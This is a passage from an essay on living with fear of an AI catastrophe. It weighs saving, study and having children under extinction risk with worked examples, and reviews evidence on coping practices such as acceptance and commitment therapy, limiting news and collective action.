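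Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness* reports that the psychologist Elaine Ryan has heard people ask, "What do I have to offer that AI can't?" She thinks AI stirs up older fears of not being good enough or not belonging. These are one psychologist's impressions. People who fear for their jobs today also worry about money, so their reactions may not be a good guide to how people would feel if they had plenty of money and no need to work.

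Successful AI would threaten different activities than extinction would. If AI cured cancer, it would end a cancer researcher's project by achieving her goal. She might mourn her career, but if she mainly wanted patients to live, she should be delighted. The safest activities are those where it matters who does them, such as a father going to his daughter's concert, because she wants him there even if someone else is more musical.

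*The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions that people might create artificial constraints to keep themselves relevant, though it questions whether this would satisfy them. For example, a hospital could reserve some diagnoses for human doctors, but the doctors might feel they were pretending. In his discussion of games, Scheffler notes that putting a hotel on a square can matter a great deal to someone playing Monopoly, though she knows it has no importance outside the game. He suspects that games are a relief partly because so much else matters, so a life of nothing but games might lose its appeal. But life in a world with safe AI would not consist only of games, because people would still have friends to comfort and children to bring up.

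Fear of extinction and fear of redundancy can together make almost any career look pointless. Suppose an engineer who works on drugs to slow ageing resigns because he expects AI either to kill everyone or to solve ageing without him. AI might progress more slowly than he expects, in which case people will still need his drugs. Even if AI solves ageing in 2045, he could have helped patients who would otherwise have died in 2040.

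### Whether to save

One content writer said online that thinking everyone might soon be dead made it very hard for her to save money or look for a job she liked. Clara can check whether her own fears justify saving less.

Suppose that in an ordinary future, a pound she saves is worth 1.5 times as much to her as a pound she spends now, because it will have earned a return and she will need it more when she is old. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of such a future, and for now she assumes that her savings are worthless otherwise. The value of a saved pound compared with a spent one is then:

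0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05

Saving is still slightly better. It breaks even when the chance of an ordinary future is 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 67 per cent. For Martin, who put the risk at 20 per cent, the ratio would have been 1.2, and at a risk of 10 per cent it would be 1.35.

A small change of opinion could therefore move Clara past the break-even point. She would still have reason to save something, because her first savings keep her out of poverty and are worth much more to her than a third holiday each year. The values in this table are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

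| What the saved pound pays for | Its value in an ordinary future | Its value at a 70% chance | Saving breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and heating in old age | 3 | 2.1 | 33% |
| A comfortable retirement | 1.5 | 1.05 | 67% |
| Extra luxuries | 1.2 | 0.84 | 83% |

As Clara becomes more worried, she should stop saving for luxuries first, then for comforts. She should stop saving for necessities only if she thinks an ordinary future is quite unlikely.

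For someone deciding whether to save, the relevant figure is the chance of avoiding catastrophe until she would spend the money. If she puts the risk at 2 per cent a year, that chance is about 90 per cent over the next five years, 67 per cent over twenty and 45 per cent over forty. She therefore has a much stronger reason to save for near-term expenses, such as a broken boiler, than for her nineties.

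Clara may also be wrong to assume that savings would be worthless in every unusual future. She won't need them if AI makes everyone rich, but she may need them badly if it takes her job and leaves her to live on what she owns. Suppose changed but survivable worlds like these make up half of her 30 per cent, and a saved pound is on average worth as much in them as a pound spent now. The ratio then rises to 1.05 + (0.15 × 1) = 1.2.

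In the simpler version, she can also compare the costs of being wrong. If she saves £100 for a comfortable retirement and the catastrophe comes, she has missed £100 of enjoyment. If she spends it and the world carries on, she is worse off by the equivalent of £50. She thinks the catastrophe is 30 per cent likely, so the expected loss is £30 from saving and £35 from spending. If she needs the £100 for food and heating in retirement, spending it would leave her worse off by the equivalent of £200 in an ordinary future, an expected loss of £140. Her worst mistake would therefore be to spend the money that would keep her from being destitute at 80.

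### Study and careers

A student can often change her plans gradually, even though a degree can't be divided up like money. She can take a year's leave, choose a shorter course or learn something useful in several possible futures. Mike Blume, for example, now earns a living from coding, whether or not the future depended on it.

A student who leaves university to campaign may spend years competing for jobs with people who have degrees if AI develops slowly. If she stays and AI makes her qualification worthless, she has lost time and fees, though not necessarily the pleasure of learning or the friends she made. If the forecasts in the latest AI Impacts survey are right, a student who graduates in 2029 has about 13 years before there is an even chance that machines can do every task better than people, but she will probably have retired before they automate every occupation.

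Someone who could do unusually valuable safety work has a stronger reason to leave her degree early, because other people would benefit as well as her. But she should compare that work with what she could do after finishing. Two more years of training might let her contribute far more, provided the catastrophe doesn't happen first.

A person may also give up money for reasons unrelated to how long the world will last. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned because he objected to the work. His resignation is not evidence that he thought the money would be useless.

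Another reason to change plans slowly is that people's estimates can change fast, as the Harvard audience's did in about an hour. If someone in that audience had left her course the next morning, she might have regretted it after hearing a good talk by a sceptic. Waiting also has a downside if the danger is close, so the case for delay is strongest when the decision is hard to undo and a few months would make little difference.

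### Whether to have children

Parenthood allows much less compromise, since Clara either has a child or doesn't. She has to consider someone else's life as well as her own.

Scheffler thinks that people would be less willing to have children who were certain to die no later than thirty days after them. But if a woman gave birth at 33 and lived to 88, her child would reach 55. Clara's fear is worse in that her child might die at six, but she thinks the child will probably grow up. Parents in Lewis's plague years also knew that their children might die young, though they had less choice about having them.

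Having estimated the risk at 30 per cent, Clara still has to decide whether it is too great to impose on a child. Two people who agree completely about AI could make opposite choices, because one may think that six happy years are well worth having even if an early death follows, while the other may think it wrong to create someone who faces such a danger.

If Clara decides against having a child because she fears an AI catastrophe, and it never comes, she may have given up something she badly wanted, and she may be too old to change her mind by the time she finds out. If she has a child and the catastrophe does come, she will have somebody else to be terrified for. In a decision about a pension, gains in one future can offset losses in another. They can't here, so it isn't obvious how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify not having a child.

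She can still adjust the timing. At 33, she could probably wait a year to see whether her estimate settles without greatly reducing her chances of having a child, but at 41 the same wait might leave her unable to have one.

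## Practices for staying concerned without despair

Once Clara has decided about her pension and whether to have a child, she still has to live day to day believing there is a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. Therapists, AI safety researchers and critics of the AI industry all have advice for people like her, but hardly anyone has tested it on people who fear extinction. Jo acknowledges that studies of treatment are limited even for AI anxiety in general.

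The best evidence for these practices comes from randomised trials on other kinds of anxiety. Climate change is a more similar threat, but most studies of climate distress are surveys, which can't show that a practice helped. The evidence on fear of AI is mainly testimony from people who found a practice useful, and those who found it useless are less likely to write about it.

### Three kinds of coping

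In 1984 the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman distinguished problem-focused coping, which means trying to change the situation that causes the distress, from emotion-focused coping, which means trying to change the distress itself. Folkman later added meaning-focused coping, in which people draw on their values and goals to keep going through something they can't fix.

| Kind of coping | What Clara might do | How it can go wrong |
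|---|---|---|
| Problem-focused | Campaign for safety laws | She exhausts herself trying to control what she can't |
| Emotion-focused | Go for a run, or talk to a friend | She drinks, or persuades herself that AI is safe |
| Meaning-focused | Decide that this year's pupils matter more than a building's lifespan | She settles on a comforting story and ignores new evidence |

Lazarus and Folkman expected people to work on a problem when they thought they could change it, and on their feelings when they thought they couldn't. One person can barely affect what AI companies do, which seems to favour working on feelings, or emotion-focused coping. But the threat may last for decades, and people can't spend every evening of that time calming themselves down. They may also be able to do something useful, even if it is small.

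Folkman developed the idea of meaning-focused coping while studying men whose partners were dying of AIDS, before doctors had an effective treatment. The men were very distressed, but they also had good moments, often while doing ordinary things such as cooking a meal their partner enjoyed. They couldn't save their partners, so they set goals they could reach.

Maria Ojala, who studied hope about the climate, also asked 293 Swedish 12-year-olds how they coped with climate change. Children who concentrated on solving the problem tended to feel worse in everyday life. Those who used more meaning-focused coping, such as reminding themselves that many other people were also working on the problem, tended to feel better. Both groups were more engaged with the environment than children who played the problem down. This was a single survey of children, but it suggests that someone facing a threat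 she can barely affect should rely mainly on meaning-focused coping. She can then add some limited action, and use emotion-focused methods on bad nights.

Some problem-focused advice does not address the problem people fear. The British Psychological Society has published advice that people who fear AI could seize control should take back control by mastering the technology, perhaps through an AI book club. This may well help someone who feels left behind at work. But learning to use a chatbot will not make someone who fears superintelligence any safer, and many people who expect catastrophe are already experts.

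### Limiting the news

Checking the news seldom makes anyone safer, even though it feels like keeping watch. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that at least 97 per cent of the time, an alarming article only reminds people of a danger they already knew about. If he is right, someone who checks 30 times a day learns at most roughly one new thing (30 × 3% = 0.9), and could have learned it by checking once. His figure is a guess, but people can count their own checks for a week and note which ones changed what they did.

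Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. People who work on AI need more, so he suggests they choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. Once they trust those sources to cover what they need to know, they can stop checking the news at other times. Jo adds that patients should avoid searching before bed or when they are already anxious.

Rodriguez recorded the interview in June 2026, before the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Someone who read one news story a day might have heard about the attack on Hugging Face a day late, but the delay would have mattered to very few people outside the industry.

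The best evidence on cutting back comes from a large 2018 experiment in which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These users became slightly happier than those who kept their accounts, but they also knew less about the news. The benefit was small and the experiment did not test limits on AI news, so such a limit is sensible to try but unproven.

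Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 63* (2026) suggests that a constant supply of catastrophic stories about AI may discourage the action their writers want. The research on fear appeals found no such backfire on average, but it mostly tested single messages. Reading several a day for a year could have a different effect.

### Limiting working hours

Many people who work on AI safety find it hard to stop in the evening, because there is always more they could do. Suppose a researcher works 60 hours a week for 26 weeks, then burns out and can't work for 13. She would have done as much by working 40 hours a week for all 39 weeks.

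The extra hours may also achieve less than they seem to. The economist John Pencavel studied records of British munitions workers in the First World War and found that those working 70 hours a week produced little more than those working 56. Research is very different from making shells, but tired researchers also make mistakes.

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a collection of advice from the AI safety community, summarises an essay by the rationalist Anna Salamon on when to sacrifice the future to an emergency. Salamon accepts that AI is an emergency in an important sense, but thinks most people would help more by working at a pace they can keep up than by burning out now. Her advice depends on timing, so someone with good reason to think the next month will be decisive could sensibly work harder than that, but should decide beforehand when to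 stop.

Free time also has to be restful. Greenberg notes that people often scroll through social media to unwind and end up more tense. He suggests replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need and that they will be glad they did, such as walking the dog. Replacing it with useful work doesn't help, because they still haven't rested.

### When the client has already weighed the evidence

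A common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is to write down a frightening thought and list the evidence for and against it. If a man thinks a friend who hasn't replied to his text must dislike him, he may remember that the friend is always slow to reply. He feels better because his fear was exaggerated.

Greenberg thinks listing the evidence is unhelpful for people who have already studied existential risk, because they have done it many times and still think the danger is real. A therapist who asks them to do it again may seem not to believe them, and probably knows less about the subject than they do.

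Jo recommends the exercise for AI anxiety, but the example in the review is a patient who thinks AI will completely replace their job and may realise that it will take over only some of their tasks. The exercise could also help someone who has read a few frightening posts and never heard a counterargument. The therapist therefore needs to find out how much the client has read before choosing a method.

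Jo also suggests that patients who avoid AI gradually start using it, beginning with something easy such as summarising a document. This is a form of exposure, which works when people learn that what they feared doesn't happen. But patients don't expect summarising a document to cause a catastrophe, so they learn nothing about the risk from superintelligence when it doesn't.

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) doesn't require the therapist and client to agree about the danger. Clients learn to notice a frightening thought without struggling against it, and to act on their values while still afraid. They accept the danger in the same way as Greenberg's dying patient, who no longer mentally rebels against it but still takes the treatment.

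Good evidence supports ACT for anxiety and other conditions. A 2015 review by Jacqueline A-Tjak and colleagues combined 39 randomised trials with 1,821 patients. Patients who had ACT improved more than those on waiting lists or receiving their usual care, and about as much as those who had established treatments such as CBT.

Fear that cancer will return resembles fear of AI in that the danger is real and the person who fears it can't remove it. Phyllis Butow and colleagues tested a therapy based partly on ACT in a study of 222 cancer survivors with severe fear of recurrence, and found that it reduced fear more than relaxation training did. But doctors can tell a cancer survivor roughly how likely a recurrence is, and a scan can reassure her for a while, while nobody can offer either to someone who is afraid of superintelligence.

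### A session with Yusuf

Yusuf is a hypothetical civil servant with a four-year-old daughter. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2040 at 25 per cent. He checks AI news about 30 times a day, often in bed, and he has stopped reading to his daughter at night because it makes him cry.

His therapist first asks about depression and suicidal thoughts, and he has neither. She then asks for the evidence behind his estimate of 25 per cent. He has read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and several replies to it, and he can explain Yann LeCun's objections better than she can. She privately thinks his estimate is too high, but some experts give higher ones. After ten minutes he is defending his estimate and feels more alone than when he arrived.

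So she leaves the number alone and asks what else he believes. Some of his other beliefs are much easier to test.

| What Yusuf believes | How he could test it |
|---|---|
| AI has a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone by 2040 | He can't test it in therapy |
| If I don't check tonight, I'll miss something I need to know | Skip the evening checks for two weeks and note what he missed |
| If I were less afraid, I'd stop caring | Compare what he did about AI in his calmest and most frightened weeks |
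| I can't enjoy anything until this is solved | Predict how much he'll enjoy a swim, go, and then rate it |

Weighing evidence can help people who are worried about AI risk if they apply it to their beliefs about checking, fear and enjoyment. For example, someone who expects not to enjoy a swim can test that belief by going for one. This test comes from behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people return to activities they used to value and often enjoy them more than they predicted.

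Next she asks him to say his worst thought aloud, "My daughter won't grow up," and then to say, "I'm having the thought that my daughter won't grow up." Jo describes this technique, called cognitive defusion, as a way to put some distance between a person and a thought. It doesn't imply that the thought is false, because the second sentence is true whether or not Yusuf's daughter grows up.

She asks what sort of father he would like to be this week if the risk stayed at 25 per cent. He wants to read to his daughter. They agree that he will do it tonight, even if he cries. He will check the news once a day, at lunchtime, and a friend who follows AI closely will ring him if anything happens that he needs to act on. He will also spend Wednesday evenings with a local campaign group, and not try to solve the problem on other evenings.

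Two weeks later, she will judge that the plan is working if he is sleeping and reading stories, even if his estimate is still 25 per cent. If he feels calm because he has left the campaign group and no longer cares what happens, she should suspect that he has given up.

### Acting and talking with other people

Yusuf's campaign group may influence a politician, and being with its other members may also do him good. In Sarah Schwartz and colleagues' 2022 survey of 284 American students, those who were more anxious about climate change tended to be more depressed, but this link was weaker among those who took part in collective action. It was not weaker among those who took individual action, such as saving energy at home. The survey can't show that campaigning protected anyone, since students who are already depressed may be less likely to join a group.

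A group can be supportive without discussing feelings. Someone from another safety-critical industry recalled regular meetings where staff from different organisations worked on shared technical problems. The meetings made a difficult safety issue easier to bear, though nobody had set them up as support groups. This fits Ozy Brennan's observation that rationalist groups usually stayed healthier when they tried to achieve something in the outside world.

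People can also get support from friends who don't share their fears. Greenberg suggests talking about the experience and leaving the facts aside. Clara might tell her mother that she finds it hard to think about AI and has been sleeping badly. Her mother can comfort her without agreeing that 30 per cent is the right figure.

Trained lay people can sometimes treat common mental health problems effectively. In a trial in Zimbabwe, lay health workers taught some of the 573 patients to work through their problems one at a time. Six months later, about 14 per cent of the patients they taught had symptoms of depression, compared with 50 per cent of those who received improved usual care. The health workers had training and supervision, so the trial doesn't show that a group of worried friends without either would do as well.

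Rethink Wellbeing, an organisation that grew out of effective altruism, runs free groups in which trained peers guide each other through CBT exercises. It planned to make AI safety workers a main audience for a round due to start in November 2026. Its operations lead says earlier rounds suggest participants can gain four to eight productive hours a week.

That would be a remarkable result, equal to 10 to 20 per cent of a 40-hour week, but the figure comes from the provider. People also tend to seek help when things are unusually bad. A woman who normally does 26 productive hours a week and joins when she is down to 20 would gain six hours by returning to normal, even if the group had no effect. Rethink Wellbeing could check for this by randomly assigning applicants to start now or three months later, then comparing the two groups just before the second one begins.

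Getting people to use support may be harder than finding people to offer it. One directory for effective altruists lists 80 therapists and coaches, but one coach had received only about a dozen enquiries from the community outside its conferences in nearly five years of work. Rethink Wellbeing also says it struggles to reach people who might benefit.

### Macy's despair workshops

Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism and an anti-nuclear activist, began running workshops on despair in the late 1970s and described them in *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983). She thought many people felt deep pain about the threat of nuclear war but hid it for fear of breaking down or seeming odd, and that hiding it used up energy and left them numb.

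In Macy's workshops, people first described their fears to each other. In one exercise, they sat in pairs and took turns finishing a sentence about what troubled them most in the world, while their partner listened without replying. Macy wanted them to see that their pain came from caring about other people, and so wasn't a sign of illness. Participants then looked for things they could do, and ended by making plans. She later applied the method to environmental destruction.

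The workshops combine several practices, each of which could plausibly help on its own. Participants learn that others feel the same, reinterpret their pain as a sign of what they value, and leave with something to do. Most of the evidence comes from participants who said they felt relieved or energised. They had chosen to attend, and most had probably hoped to feel that way.

Macy's explanation is more doubtful than her method because it assumes that hidden feelings do harm until people release them. Trials have found that a single session of talking through a recent trauma doesn't prevent post-traumatic stress disorder and may make some people worse. Macy's participants were afraid of a future event, so they may have responded differently. Someone like Yusuf, who already thinks about extinction 30 times a day, hardly needs help to feel more afraid. A workshop like Macy's might suit someone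 who has never told anybody that she is afraid.

### What the AI safety community advises

Scammell and DivineMango first published their collection in April 2022, the same month as Yudkowsky's essay on dying with dignity. They warn that advice that helps one person may harm another. For example, a call to heroic responsibility might motivate someone who feels helpless but overwhelm someone who already feels responsible for everything.

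A recommended starting point is advice from Ruby, a LessWrong user, that any strategy for living with a high estimate of the risk should keep people in touch with reality, even when this is uncomfortable. Another user, Valentine, argues that if someone's body is preparing for an emergency, but nothing they do in the next few minutes will affect their survival, their body is misreading the situation, even if their estimate of the risk is correct.

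In his series of posts *Replacing Guilt*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2015) describes people who watch television for hours and then use their guilt to force themselves to work the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop working before they collapse. Soares aims to remove guilt as a motive altogether. He asks readers to imagine that there is nothing they "should" be doing, and to notice what they still want to work on. They can then choose whichever available action seems most likely to lead to a good future. If they make a mistake, they learn from it and choose again.

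The evidence for the series consists of personal testimony. Akash, a reader who had studied psychology for several years, thought nearly everyone he knew should at least look at it. But Soares reported that three people had told him he had broken their motivation. One could no longer force himself to work, and another cared less about what he was working on. Soares thought he had partly intended this, since guilt can do harm in the long run, but he still had to help them find something to replace the guilt.

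Duncan Sabien's essay *A Way To Be Okay*, from 2023, is about how people judge themselves. Sabien thought it frighteningly likely that he would die before his child's twelfth birthday. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. People lose nothing by failing to take an option they never really had.
2. If they can be content only when something outside their control happens, someone else or mere chance decides whether they are.
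3. They can choose a different test of success: whether they did the best they could with what they had.
4. Extinction would still be a terrible tragedy, but it couldn't make them fail that test.

He gives the example of a pupil who can't be happy until her parents admit they were unfair. They may never admit it, so she would do better to choose another goal.

Doing one's best can become another impossible standard, since a tired campaigner can always imagine having made one more phone call. Sabien answers that if no real person could have achieved that best, it was never an option. Someone prone to guilt may find this hard to believe late at night.

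Soares writes in *Replacing Guilt* that people "will be measured only by what actually happens", which seems to contradict Sabien. A researcher who cares only about her effort might spend ten years on a useless project and feel content. But she can follow both writers if she judges her plans by their results and herself by her effort. If an experiment fails, she should change the plan but needn't conclude that she is a bad person.

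*Another Way to Be Okay*, which Gretta Duleba wrote alongside Sabien's essay, is for people who are "pretty freaked out" about any large threat, including climate change and pandemics. According to Scammell and DivineMango, its suggestions centre on acceptance and being present. It therefore has much in common with ACT, so the ACT trials give it some indirect support.

### The critics' remedy

All this advice assumes that the fear may be justified. Bender and colleagues instead offer anxious people a reason to doubt that it is. To help people stay "grounded", they tell them to start anywhere on a list of books, articles and podcasts and take as much as they find helpful.

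This resembles the CBT exercise, except that the list contains only one side of the argument. It could greatly help someone who panicked after reading Jacob Coxon's posts and didn't know that informed people disagreed with him. But it won't help Yusuf, who already knows the objections. Reading only the critics is also no better a way to weigh the evidence than reading only Yudkowsky.

The critics also recommend paying attention to harms that AI already causes, advice that Wink (2026) draws from Bender and Hanna's book in *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”*. Focusing on these harms is good problem-focused coping because people can often affect them and see the result. For instance, a mother can help her daughter's school write rules about sexual deepfakes, whatever she thinks about superintelligence. Blashki, a doctor, has noticed that patients' anxiety usually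 eases when their concerns become specific and they can act on them. He suggests asking who is responsible when an organisation uses AI and how the organisation handles mistakes.

This work relieves little of the fear felt by someone who still thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Present harms can also be just as distressing, and Bender and colleagues admit that one of the books on their list is depressing.

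### Whether calm makes people complacent

Some people are reluctant to feel better because they think fear makes them useful. Rodriguez told Greenberg that she found it hard to stop believing that fear and guilt would make her work as hard as she wanted to. Greenberg agreed that harsh self-criticism often improves performance, though he thinks it takes a heavy psychological toll and may not last. The three readers who lost their motivation after reading Soares are further evidence that the worry is reasonable.

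Research on politics gives the objection more support. Brett Ford and colleagues found that Hillary Clinton voters who made themselves feel better by thinking differently about Donald Trump's 2016 victory were also less inclined to take political action. If the same is true of AI, a therapy that made the danger seem smaller could make people less likely to campaign against it.

People can become calmer without thinking the danger is smaller. Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) helps people decide what they want to do about a danger without trying to change their estimate of it. In Ojala's survey of 12-year-olds, those who used meaning-focused coping tended to feel better and be more engaged. This doesn't prove that calmer AI safety workers would do more, but it is a reason to prefer these methods to simple reassurance.

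How much a person would lose by becoming calmer also depends on what the fear was making them do. Yusuf's 30 daily checks protected nobody, so he can give them up without becoming less useful. If fear instead led him to write to his member of parliament every week, he should watch whether he still writes once he feels better. A therapist should treat a patient who is suffering and wants help, even if misery makes him a more energetic campaigner.

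Scammell and DivineMango describe a riskier ideal, a sense of being okay that lasts even if the chance of solving alignment falls to zero. Someone who feels equally well whatever happens may stop noticing bad news, which Scammell and DivineMango try to prevent by insisting that people face the problem directly. Another useful safeguard would be to give a friend a note of what would require a change of plan, like the engineer's note about leaving her company.

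### People who can't act

"Take action" is poor advice for someone who has no useful way to act. A care worker with two jobs may have no free evenings, and a foreign student may worry that protesting will endanger her visa. Some people in Greenberg's survey felt less anxious once they started work, but many people who want to work on AI safety can't get into the field. The MATS training programme, for example, has recently accepted only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants.

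Telling people that action cures anxiety could make some of them feel worse, because they may blame themselves if they stay anxious. They may also do something pointless just to feel in control, or join a group that promises them a role and then takes over their lives.

They can still use most of the other practices. The care worker can limit the news, tell a friend she is frightened, and decide what matters to her this year. If she becomes depressed, behavioural activation may also help, and the activities don't have to involve AI. She could start singing again or have lunch with her sister. If she also wants to do something about the risk, she can sign a petition in two minutes, and she needn't feel guilty that she has no time to do more.
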